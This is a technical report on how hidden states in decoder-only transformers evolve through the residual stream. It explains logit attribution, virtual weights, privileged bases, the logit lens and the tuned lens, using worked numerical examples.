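# How hidden states evolve through a decoder-only transformer: the residual stream and what it shows about the next token

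## How a decoder-only transformer turns tokens into a prediction

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Most large language models have this design, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the open-weight gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025. The original transformer was a translation system that also had an encoder to read the source sentence, which decoder-only models omit. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. Each layer adds to that vector, and the model computes its prediction from the final value. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and its value after each layer a hidden state.

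The experiments in this report examine how a hidden state changes from layer to layer and how early an observer could tell from it which token is coming. They are hard to follow without knowing how the model computes a prediction, which one short prompt is enough to show.

### From text to vectors

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses the example "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the expected next word is "Seattle". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, and rarer ones are split into pieces. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive guide to GPT-2, gives the example of "empowers", which splits into "em" and "powers". For simplicity, we will treat each of the six words in the prompt as one token.

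The model looks up each token's embedding, which is one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, a row has 768 numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives rows of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so the table holds about 579 million parameters. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, while gpt-oss rotates some of the vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on the position.

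At this stage, the vector at "downtown" would be the same in any other text, apart from the effect of position, so it contains nothing about the Space Needle.

### Inside one block

The vectors now pass through a stack of blocks, also called layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, 24 or 36 in the two gpt-oss models. Every block has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer. If $h$ is the state that enters the block at one position, the block computes

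$$a = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = h + a$$

$$m = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + m$$

The two plus signs are the residual connections. Each sublayer computes a vector from a normalised copy of the state $h$, then adds that vector to $h$ instead of overwriting it. The added vector is the sublayer's write. GPT-2 small makes 24 writes at each position, two per block, and *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) uses the same count.

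Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so in the equation above it also takes in the normalised states of all earlier positions. Three linear maps turn each state into a query, a key and a value. To compute the write at "downtown", the model takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position up to and including its own. It divides these scores by a constant and converts them into weights that add up to one. Then it averages the value vectors with those weights, and a last matrix maps the average back to the width of the stream. If the weight on "Needle" is 0.7, most of the write at "downtown" comes from the state at "Needle". This is how the identity of a landmark can reach the position where the model has to name a city. One such unit is called an attention head, and a layer runs many of them in parallel (12 in GPT-2 small, 64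 in gpt-oss). A layer is usually described as joining the heads' results together and multiplying them by one big matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is mathematically the same as every head adding its own write to the stream.

The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time and uses the same weights at all of them. It multiplies the normalised state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output as a sum over neurons,

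$$m = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

where $n_u$ measures how strongly neuron $u$ responds to the current state and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that belongs to that neuron. So each neuron matches a pattern and, when the pattern is there, pushes the stream in a set direction. The gpt-oss models replace the single MLP with 32 or 128 smaller ones ("experts") and use four of them per token, but the outcome is still one vector that the block adds to the stream.

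Norm is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. RMSNorm, a substitute that Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, requires less computation because it skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Without the learned parameters, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into (−1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the vector to (6, 8) changes neither result, so a sublayer receives the direction of the stream but not its length.

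The position of the normalisation also matters. In the original transformer, each sublayer normalised the sum, $\mathrm{Norm}(h + a)$, and so rescaled everything that earlier sublayers had written. The block above uses the pre-norm design, which normalises the stream itself only once, just before the prediction. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, explained that the older design was hard to train because its gradients near the output are large at the start, so a normal learning rate destabilises training. With that design, their German-to-English translator reached a BLEU score (overlap with human translations) of only 8.45 without a slow warm-up of the learning rate, against about 34 with one. Pre-norm models trained well without the warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard, though there are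 newer variants such as Peri-LN, which also normalises each write before adding it to the stream. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) found Peri-LN more stable than pre-norm.

### From the last state to a probability

After the last block, the model normalises the state at "downtown" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Some models reuse the embedding matrix for this step. The gpt-oss models have two separate matrices, which is why their model card lists 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together.

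Softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a vocabulary of just three tokens, logits of 4 for "Seattle", 2 for "Portland" and 1 for "Chicago" give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. Because a matrix multiplication turns the normalised state into logits, we can also split a logit into the contributions of individual writes. The model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again.

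Much of the research on intermediate layers compares one such distribution with another, say a guess from halfway up with the final output. The standard measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the final output $P$ gives "Seattle" a probability of 90% and everything else 10%. If the halfway guess $Q$ is 50/50, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the guess is already 80/20, the divergence is about 0.04, and if the two distributions are identical, it is zero. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, to 0.51 in the 50/50 case, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

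### The grid of positions and layers

So far the prompt has had one interesting position, the last. But the model computes a state at every position and every depth, and these states form a grid. Here it is for a 12-layer model, with $h_i^l$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $l$:

| | The | Space | Needle | is | in | downtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Space | Needle | is | in | downtown | Seattle |
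| After layer 12 | $h_1^{12}$ | $h_2^{12}$ | $h_3^{12}$ | $h_4^{12}$ | $h_5^{12}$ | $h_6^{12}$ |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| After layer 1 | $h_1^1$ | $h_2^1$ | $h_3^1$ | $h_4^1$ | $h_5^1$ | $h_6^1$ |
| Embedding | $h_1^0$ | $h_2^0$ | $h_3^0$ | $h_4^0$ | $h_5^0$ | $h_6^0$ |

Within a forward pass, residual connections carry information up through the layers at each position, and attention carries it up and to the right, from earlier positions to later ones. It never moves left or down. If the state at "Needle" first contains "Seattle" after layer 9, attention can bring that to "downtown" in layer 10 at the earliest. Information can return to the bottom only through the token the model emits, which becomes the next input. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) stresses how little information this route can carry. A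 token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The paper cites an experiment on questions that need two steps of recall, where some failures arose because the model finished the first step in too late a layer for the second step to use the result. Feeding the late state back into an earlier layer fixed up to 66% of those failures.

The second row of the table shows that the state at each position starts as the embedding of one token and has to end as a prediction of the next. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured this change in language models they had trained. They gathered states for millions of occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and estimated how much a state's cluster reveals about the input token and about the next one. Information about the input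 token fell from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token rose. Clustering discards detail, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact amounts.

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) matched the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, to vocabulary tokens at every layer for 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. The best matches changed from the input token to the next token around layer 17, about two thirds of the way up. The switch was not clean, and it differed between positions. In one article, the state at "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20 and then to "instrument", a sensible guess, although the text continued with "chord". At other positions, the middle layers decoded to unrelated tokens such as "ReusableCell". The middle states may have little to do with any particular token, or this decoding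 method may just fail there.

Another reason not to expect a state to look like a next-token guess at every layer is that later positions read keys and values computed from it, so it has to be useful to them too. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that serving later positions competes with predicting the next token. They trained models with an extra position after every token, so that one set of vectors could serve later positions and another could make the prediction. Prediction loss fell at all five model sizes they tried, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. A control with the same extra computation but no separation improved less, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

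### The residual stream and its features

The plus signs in the block equations come from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported that deeper networks could do worse than shallower ones even on their own training data. This was surprising because the extra layers could in principle pass their input along unchanged, but ordinary layers seem hard to train to do this. They therefore had each group of layers compute a correction $F(x)$ and output $F(x) + x$, so that passing the input along only requires pushing $F$ to zero. On the ImageNet benchmark, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of a plain network from 27.9% to 28.5%, but lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0% when each group's input was added to its output.

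The name "residual stream" came later, from Elhage and colleagues in 2021. They described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers pass information to one another. Many people had previously called these vectors embeddings, which suggests that each one simply describes its own token. Elhage and colleagues also noted that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It is therefore usually unhelpful to ask what a single entry of a hidden state means.

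Directions are a better bet. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this is a landmark", and the common working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the stream. The state is then approximately a sum,

$$h \approx x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

with $W_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ its strength. The classic illustration comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

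A stream of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles, and a model presumably has use for far more features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In one experiment, a tiny network had to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and spread them out like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at about 0.31 of full strength. This is tolerable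 if the two are rarely active together, and in high-dimensional spaces the overlaps can be much smaller. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network still drops some features, from full superposition, in which it represents them all.

These are small networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real ones. If it does apply, the value along a direction in a hidden state will rarely reflect only one feature.

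### The kinds of evidence

Some properties follow from the arithmetic of the running sum and hold for any pre-norm model, whatever its weights. Everything else takes experiments, and different methods reveal different things. Vocabulary readouts turn an intermediate state into token scores, which show what someone could already read off at that depth but not whether the model uses it. Measurements of length, direction and dimension show how much each layer changes the state, though not what the change means. To find out what the output depends on, researchers have to intervene by removing a layer, or copying a state from one run into another, and checking whether the prediction changes. Following features across layers can identify what a state contains and which later components respond to it. Models trained with a different residual path help separate the effects of the plain running sum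 from behavior that any network trained to predict the next token would show.

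## What the arithmetic of the running sum establishes

Because every sublayer adds its write to the state it receives, the final state at one position of an $L$-layer model is a long sum:

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + m^l\right)$$

Here $h^0$ is the embedding, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs that layer $l$'s attention and MLP add to the stream. In GPT-2 small the sum has 25 terms. Splitting each attention output into its 12 heads gives 157 terms, plus some constant bias vectors. The equation is exact for any pre-norm model and any text, even before training. But it doesn't explain a prediction by itself, because later outputs depend on earlier ones and the model normalises the sum before computing the logits.

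### Splitting a logit among the writes

Each token has its own vector $u$ in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product of $u$ with the normalised final state. Let $\rho$ be the root mean square of that state, and fold RMSNorm's learned scale, or gain, into $u$. The difference between the logits of tokens B and A is then

$$z_B - z_A = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big( w\cdot h^0 + \sum_l w\cdot a^l + \sum_l w\cdot m^l \Big), \qquad w = u_B - u_A$$

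Direct logit attribution takes $\rho$ from the complete final state, holds it fixed, and credits each write with its own term in the sum. This also works for LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean is linear and only the division is not. Researchers usually split the difference between two tokens' logits rather than a single token's probability. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) explains that the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exactly linear in the normalised final state, while the log-probability of a single token is not.

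In a toy model, the stream has only two numbers. Token A's logit is the first number of the normalised state, token B's is the second, and the gain is 1. The embedding is (1, 0), attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP adds (1, 1), so the final state is (2, 3) and $\rho = \sqrt{(4+9)/2} \approx 2.55$.

| Term | Vector | B minus A before normalisation | Direct logit attribution | Change in B's normalised lead as the term arrives |
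|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.392 | −1.414 |
| Attention write | (0, 2) | +2 | +0.784 | +2.046 |
| MLP write | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.240 |
| Total | (2, 3) | +1 | +0.392 | +0.392 |

The MLP write adds the same amount to both tokens' logits, so direct logit attribution assigns it no effect on B's lead. But the write also makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and the lead shrinks. If we normalise the state just before the write, (1, 2), B leads by 0.632, and after the write it leads by 0.392. With just these two tokens in the vocabulary, B's probability drops from 65% to 60%.

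This is why recent papers can describe the same calculation as either exact or approximate. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) presents the split as exact, which it is in the sense that, given the actual $\rho$, the terms add up to the actual difference. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the direct score as an approximation because the final normalisation is nonlinear. Every write helps to determine the $\rho$ that divides all the others, so one write's contribution can't be separated from the rest.

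Direct logit attribution can be far off as a prediction of what would happen without a write. If we subtract the attention write from the final state in the example and normalise again, the state becomes (2, 1) and B's lead falls from 0.392 to −0.632. That is a change of 1.025, whereas direct logit attribution gave 0.784. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports this comparison for the attention heads of a GPT-2 model. On average, the attribution differed from the effect of subtracting a head's write by about 49% of the typical size of that effect. In versions of the model without LayerNorm, the two quantities were identical.

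A write that points exactly along the existing stream is an extreme case. If a later layer added another (2, 3), the state would double to (4, 6) and no logit would change, but direct logit attribution would give the new write half of B's lead. *READ* (2026), which deals with the same problem in a video classifier, instead averages the gradient of the normalised score along the path from the state before a block's write to the state after it. In the two-number model, this method produces the last column of the table, which also adds up to 0.392 but gives the MLP a negative share because it weakens the lead. But the method credits early writes as though the model were about to make its prediction at that depth.

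Holding $\rho$ fixed is still useful for describing how the logits were produced, and in practice the sums come close to the true values. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the terms in one example added up to within 0.04 of a true difference of 4.31 logits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found average errors below 0.05 nats (the natural-log units for logit differences) in a Qwen model and in SmolLM3. The contributions were also fairly spread out. In Qwen, 14 heads supplied half of the direct swing between the candidate answers, and 46 supplied 80%.

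Sometimes no part of the sum gives the right answer alone. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic, trained a one-layer model without normalisation, so its logits split exactly into contributions from the direct path, attention and the MLP. The model correctly predicts "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN". The direct path from the current token gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" gets the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score.

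### Virtual weights and paths

The same arithmetic applies between layers. When a later layer multiplies the stream by its input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, it multiplies every earlier write by that matrix too. If an earlier layer wrote with an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ describes how strongly each of its units drives each unit of the later layer. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 writes (0, 2) at full strength and a neuron in layer 9 takes the dot product of the stream with (0.5, −1). The virtual weight between them is −2, although six layers separate them and this weight is not one of the model's parameters.

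Normalisation complicates things here too. Elhage and colleagues fold LayerNorm's fixed parts into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves one scale factor that varies with the text and the position. All writes that a layer reads at a position share that factor, so we can compare them. Comparing routes through different layers is harder because their scale factors differ.

In models that have attention but no MLPs, we can follow the multiplication all the way from the input tokens to the logits. With no layers at all, the model only multiplies an embedding by the unembedding matrix, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A single attention layer adds one term per head:

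$$\text{logits} = \text{(direct path)} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{(path through that head)}$$

This way of writing out the model is called path expansion. The attention weights depend on the text through a softmax, so Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once, recording all the attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

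Each head in a one-layer model then implements rules about three tokens, such as raising the score of "mind" if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in". The same head might also have learned "keep … at bay". The current token determines how much the head attends to "keep", but not which next tokens "keep" makes more likely. A head that has learned both phrases must therefore also raise "bay" after "in", which is an error. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the expanded matrices, which is decent evidence that the expansion captures something real about how these models behave.

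With two layers of 12 heads each, the expansion has 169 terms: one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the 144 combined paths together had little effect on the loss. First-layer heads did affect the second layer by changing which positions its heads attended to, which let the model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The expansion doesn't show this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed, so a complete account also has to expand the calculation of the attention scores.

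The expansion fails for MLPs because a neuron's nonlinear response to a sum generally differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. This restriction is serious because, as Elhage and colleagues note, MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Limited room and erased writes

All of this communication has to fit into one vector. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and they share those dimensions to communicate with just as many neurons in later layers.

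In Anthropic's one-layer model, the table of direct effects from each of 4,096 input tokens on each of 4,096 output tokens has 16.8 million entries. The model makes that table by multiplying two matrices through a stream of 256 dimensions, and those matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers, so it cannot set every entry independently. The largest entry for the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", although that pair never occurs in the training data, so the entry can only make predictions worse. Other contributions usually outweigh it, so a large virtual weight does not necessarily matter. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output, across the whole model, raised the loss by just 0.01 nats.

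A model short of room might also need to remove old information. The equations include no decay, so whatever a component writes stays in the sum until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such removal in some neurons that wrote almost the opposite of the direction they responded to, and in some heads that attended mostly to their own position and appeared to write a negative copy of what they read there. They suggested that these components were managing the stream's memory, though such weights could also delete information only under certain conditions.

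*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers, where direct logit attribution is misleading. A head in the first layer writes to the stream, and several heads in the third layer consistently remove what it wrote. Suppose the first head's write raises a token's score by 2 and the later heads lower it by 2. The attribution makes these effects look independent, but the later heads are only deleting the earlier vector and would have little to delete without it. The first head may still have been important, because the layers in between could use its write before it was removed.

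Even without erasure, direct attribution misses the effects a write has through later layers. In the two-number example, suppose the MLP is a single neuron that computes $\max(0, h_2 - h_1)$ and writes (1, 1) times the result, ignoring the normalisation of its input. After the attention write, the state is (1, 2), so the neuron computes 1 and the MLP writes (1, 1), as before. If we delete the attention write before the MLP runs, the state is (1, 0), the neuron computes 0, and B ends up behind by 1.414. The attention write therefore changes B's margin by 1.806, while its direct attribution is 0.784. In real models, later components sometimes also compensate for a missing write, which researchers call self-repair.

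If an attention head copies "Seattle" from the position of "Needle" to the last position, direct logit attribution credits that head. It gives no credit to the layers that computed the city at "Needle", because they wrote to the residual stream at that position, not the last one.

### Why some coordinates are special anyway

Rotating the stream together with its matrices doesn't change the model's output. In the two-number example, a 90-degree rotation turns the final state (2, 3) into (−3, 2), token A's vector (1, 0) into (0, 1), and token B's vector into (−1, 0). The dot products are still 2 and 3, and the root mean square is the same because rotation preserves length. We should therefore expect a feature to point in an arbitrary direction and spread over many coordinates.

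Trained models don't look like this. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers, a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point. They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are. The entries of a vector pointing in a random direction should have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the model's states was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation.

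They then tested the obvious explanations. A model with a version of RMSNorm unaffected by rotation had outliers just as extreme, which is evidence against blaming LayerNorm's slightly different treatment of the coordinates. Two results are also evidence against the idea that rounding errors favour storing large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating all of a trained model's matrices hardly affected its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the sublayers performed as well as the original. When all sublayers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, while the outliers appeared in the coordinates inside the sublayers.

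That left Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, as the main candidate. Adam scales the update of each weight separately, so it depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not consider Adam's role proved. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a model of 12 million parameters with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, and the special coordinates did not appear. This makes Adam the likely cause, at least in small models. The special coordinates don't contradict the rotation argument, which concerns what a model can compute and not which of many equivalent versions training will find.

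### Additive does not mean linear

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the stream has a "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects to this language in a note called *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He agrees that a late state is the sum of the earlier writes, but says this doesn't tell us what happens if we change one of them. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector $v$ to a hidden state. The later states do not simply shift by $v$, because every later sublayer receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly.

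The neuron from the previous example shows that he is right. Add $v = (2, 0)$ to the state (1, 2) before the MLP. The state becomes (3, 2), the neuron's value drops to zero, and the final state is (3, 2). If the change had carried through unaltered, the final state would have been (2, 3) + (2, 0) = (4, 3). The preferred token also differs from the one before the change. Adding up the original writes would not have predicted how much the final state changed.

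Hewitt goes further and argues that residual connections are irrelevant to this linearity, because a network without them is also "linear" in its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. This is formally true, but the difference in weights is important. An earlier layer with a weight of zero has no direct effect on the output, so there is nothing to attribute to it. In a residual network, every write has a weight of one in the final state, from which the model computes its logits. This makes direct logit attribution and virtual weights possible.

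Some of his details also don't fit the models this report is about. His unrolled sum leaves out the embedding. More importantly, his formula normalises the MLP's output, which would suit Peri-LN models. He therefore concludes that what the MLP adds to the residual stream isn't even linear in its neurons' values. A pre-norm model normalises only the MLP's input, so the MLP still adds an exact weighted sum of its neurons' fixed vectors.

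Additivity does not guarantee that steering will work, or that applying the unembedding to a middle layer will reveal what the model is about to predict, and Hewitt is mainly worried about the inference that it does. He accepts that such methods often work to some extent, and suggests that residual connections may make additive solutions easier to learn. Only experiments can show whether the methods work.

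### Extending the decomposition through the nonlinear parts

There are two recent attempts to carry the decomposition further. One freezes the nonlinear parts at the values they take on a particular text. In Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, the frozen quantities are the denominators of the normalisations, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP activation. The final state $y$ then becomes a sum over the input embeddings,

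$$y = \sum_i J_i(x)\, x_i$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for each input token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, multiplying them by the embeddings reproduced the output with a relative error of around one in a million at ordinary 32-bit precision.

The $(x)$ in the formula shows that the matrices depend on the entire text and are valid only for that text. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies a number by its sigmoid. At an input of 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so the output is 1.76. If we freeze the factor at 0.881, we get the correct output at 2, but at an input of 1 we get 0.881 instead of 0.731. The frozen factor doesn't even describe small changes near 2, where the true slope is about 1.09. A detached Jacobian therefore differs from the ordinary Jacobian, whose entries are true slopes. Researchers can average the ordinary Jacobian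 over many texts to build a different kind of readout.

The tiny error is also less impressive than it sounds, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps one to the other. These matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights and have a simple structure. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix in the models that Golden examined. Many of the output directions decoded to plausible next words or to words about bridges and the San Francisco area.

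The other approach freezes nothing and keeps a remainder. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an imaginary model in which every block is linear. With $L$ blocks, such a model splits exactly into $2^L$ paths, or 4,096 for 12 blocks, because each path either goes through a given block or skips it. For nonlinear blocks, the paper uses jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off after a chosen number of terms. When a block's input is a sum, expanding the block around each part gives one estimate of its output for the whole sum, and the method replaces the output with a weighted average of these estimates.

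For example, if a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, receives the sum of 3 and −1, it outputs 2. Applying the ReLU to each part separately and adding the results gives 3, so simply splitting the input fails. A first-order expansion around 3 gives 3 + 1 × (−1) = 2, and one around −1 gives 0, so putting all the weight on the first gives the exact output. If the parts had been 1 and −3, the second expansion would have needed all the weight, so here, too, the decomposition can depend on the input. For general networks, the remainder contains whatever the weighted estimates miss, and Chen and colleagues point out that using more Taylor terms doesn't generally make it vanish.

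The logits from their expansions had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.85 to 1 with the true logits in two GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo 2.7B. However, two sets of logits can have a high cosine similarity and still give different top tokens. For example, (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have different top tokens but a cosine similarity of 0.997, because adding the same constant to every logit changes cosine similarity but not the softmax output.

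Chen and colleagues sometimes accept a large remainder, keeping only paths that bypass attention, so that they can calculate which token pairs a model favours without running it on any text. They used this method to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version. The chat version scored 0 on a toxicity benchmark, compared with 21 for the original, but the total weight on toxic word pairs barely changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. Given the hardest prompts, the chat version still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. This fits their view that fine-tuning hid the associations rather than deleting them, though the calculation leaves out nearly everything the model does with context.

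The framework also covers the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state. In the language of jets, this is an expansion with no correction terms, because it uses the output computed from the intermediate state as the estimate of the final output. The remainder contains the effect of everything the later layers add, and the algebra sets no general limit on its size.

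## Reading a next-token guess at every layer

The final normalisation and the unembedding accept any vector of the right length, so we can apply them to a state from halfway up the model as easily as to the last one. This is the logit lens. For the state $h^l$ after layer $l$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^l)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalisation. Softmax turns the result into probabilities, as it does at the last layer. To get the true logits, we would have to add all the later writes to $h^l$ before normalising. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

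In the two-number example, the lens gives token B a probability of 20% at the embedding, 65% after the attention write, and 60% after the MLP write, where the reading is the model's output. The KL divergence from that output is 0.39 for the first reading and 0.007 for the second. The second reading is close only because the MLP write changes little in this example. With a different MLP, the same state would still give 65%, but the output could be far from that.

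### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2, and where it failed

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, using the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. The readings moved gradually towards the final distribution and often came close to it long before the last layer. Some of the lowest layers gave nonsense. Higher layers gave tokens of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better guesses. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at one stage and "oregressive" only later.

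Not every guess formed gradually. In a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers, even though copying a repeated phrase seems easy. The early states also almost never decoded to the input token, whereas Lys and colleagues found that the states in Gemma-2-2B matched the input token best until about two thirds of the way through the layers.

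The lens might not have worked, because a network could use different coordinates for its vectors at each layer without losing any information. The unembedding would then turn the middle states into gibberish. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't change coordinates this way. Residual connections keep the old state in place, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

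These reasons apply to many other models too, but the lens worked much less well on some of them. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models, and that running the state through the model's last layer before decoding it helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B below layer 21, even with this extension. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

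Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased. They averaged its probabilities over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers (a bit is about 0.69 of the natural-log units used above). By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

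The bias matters because people like to read the sequence of guesses as a belief that changes as evidence comes in. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% at some layer, and the model's final output gives it an average of 4%. We could then predict the rise without looking at the text. A rational forecaster's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, so at least part of the movement must come from the lens.

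### Training a translator for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a replacement, first passes the state through an affine map, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^l + b_l)$$

Each layer has its own translator, made up of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$. The vector corrects for the assumption that later layers add nothing. If they add roughly the same thing on every text, their average addition is a better estimate than zero. In the two-number example, adding a constant of (1, 1) would change the 65% reading to the correct 60%.

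The matrix deals with what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, in which a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. They compared the covariance of the hidden states, which records how the coordinates vary together, between all pairs of layers in Pythia 12B. After they removed two outlier coordinates that dominated the comparison from layer 4 on, the covariances became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is a problem for a method that decodes every layer as if it were the last.

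To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues kept the language model fixed and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(P_{\text{final}} \,\|\, P_{\text{lens},\,l})\big]$$

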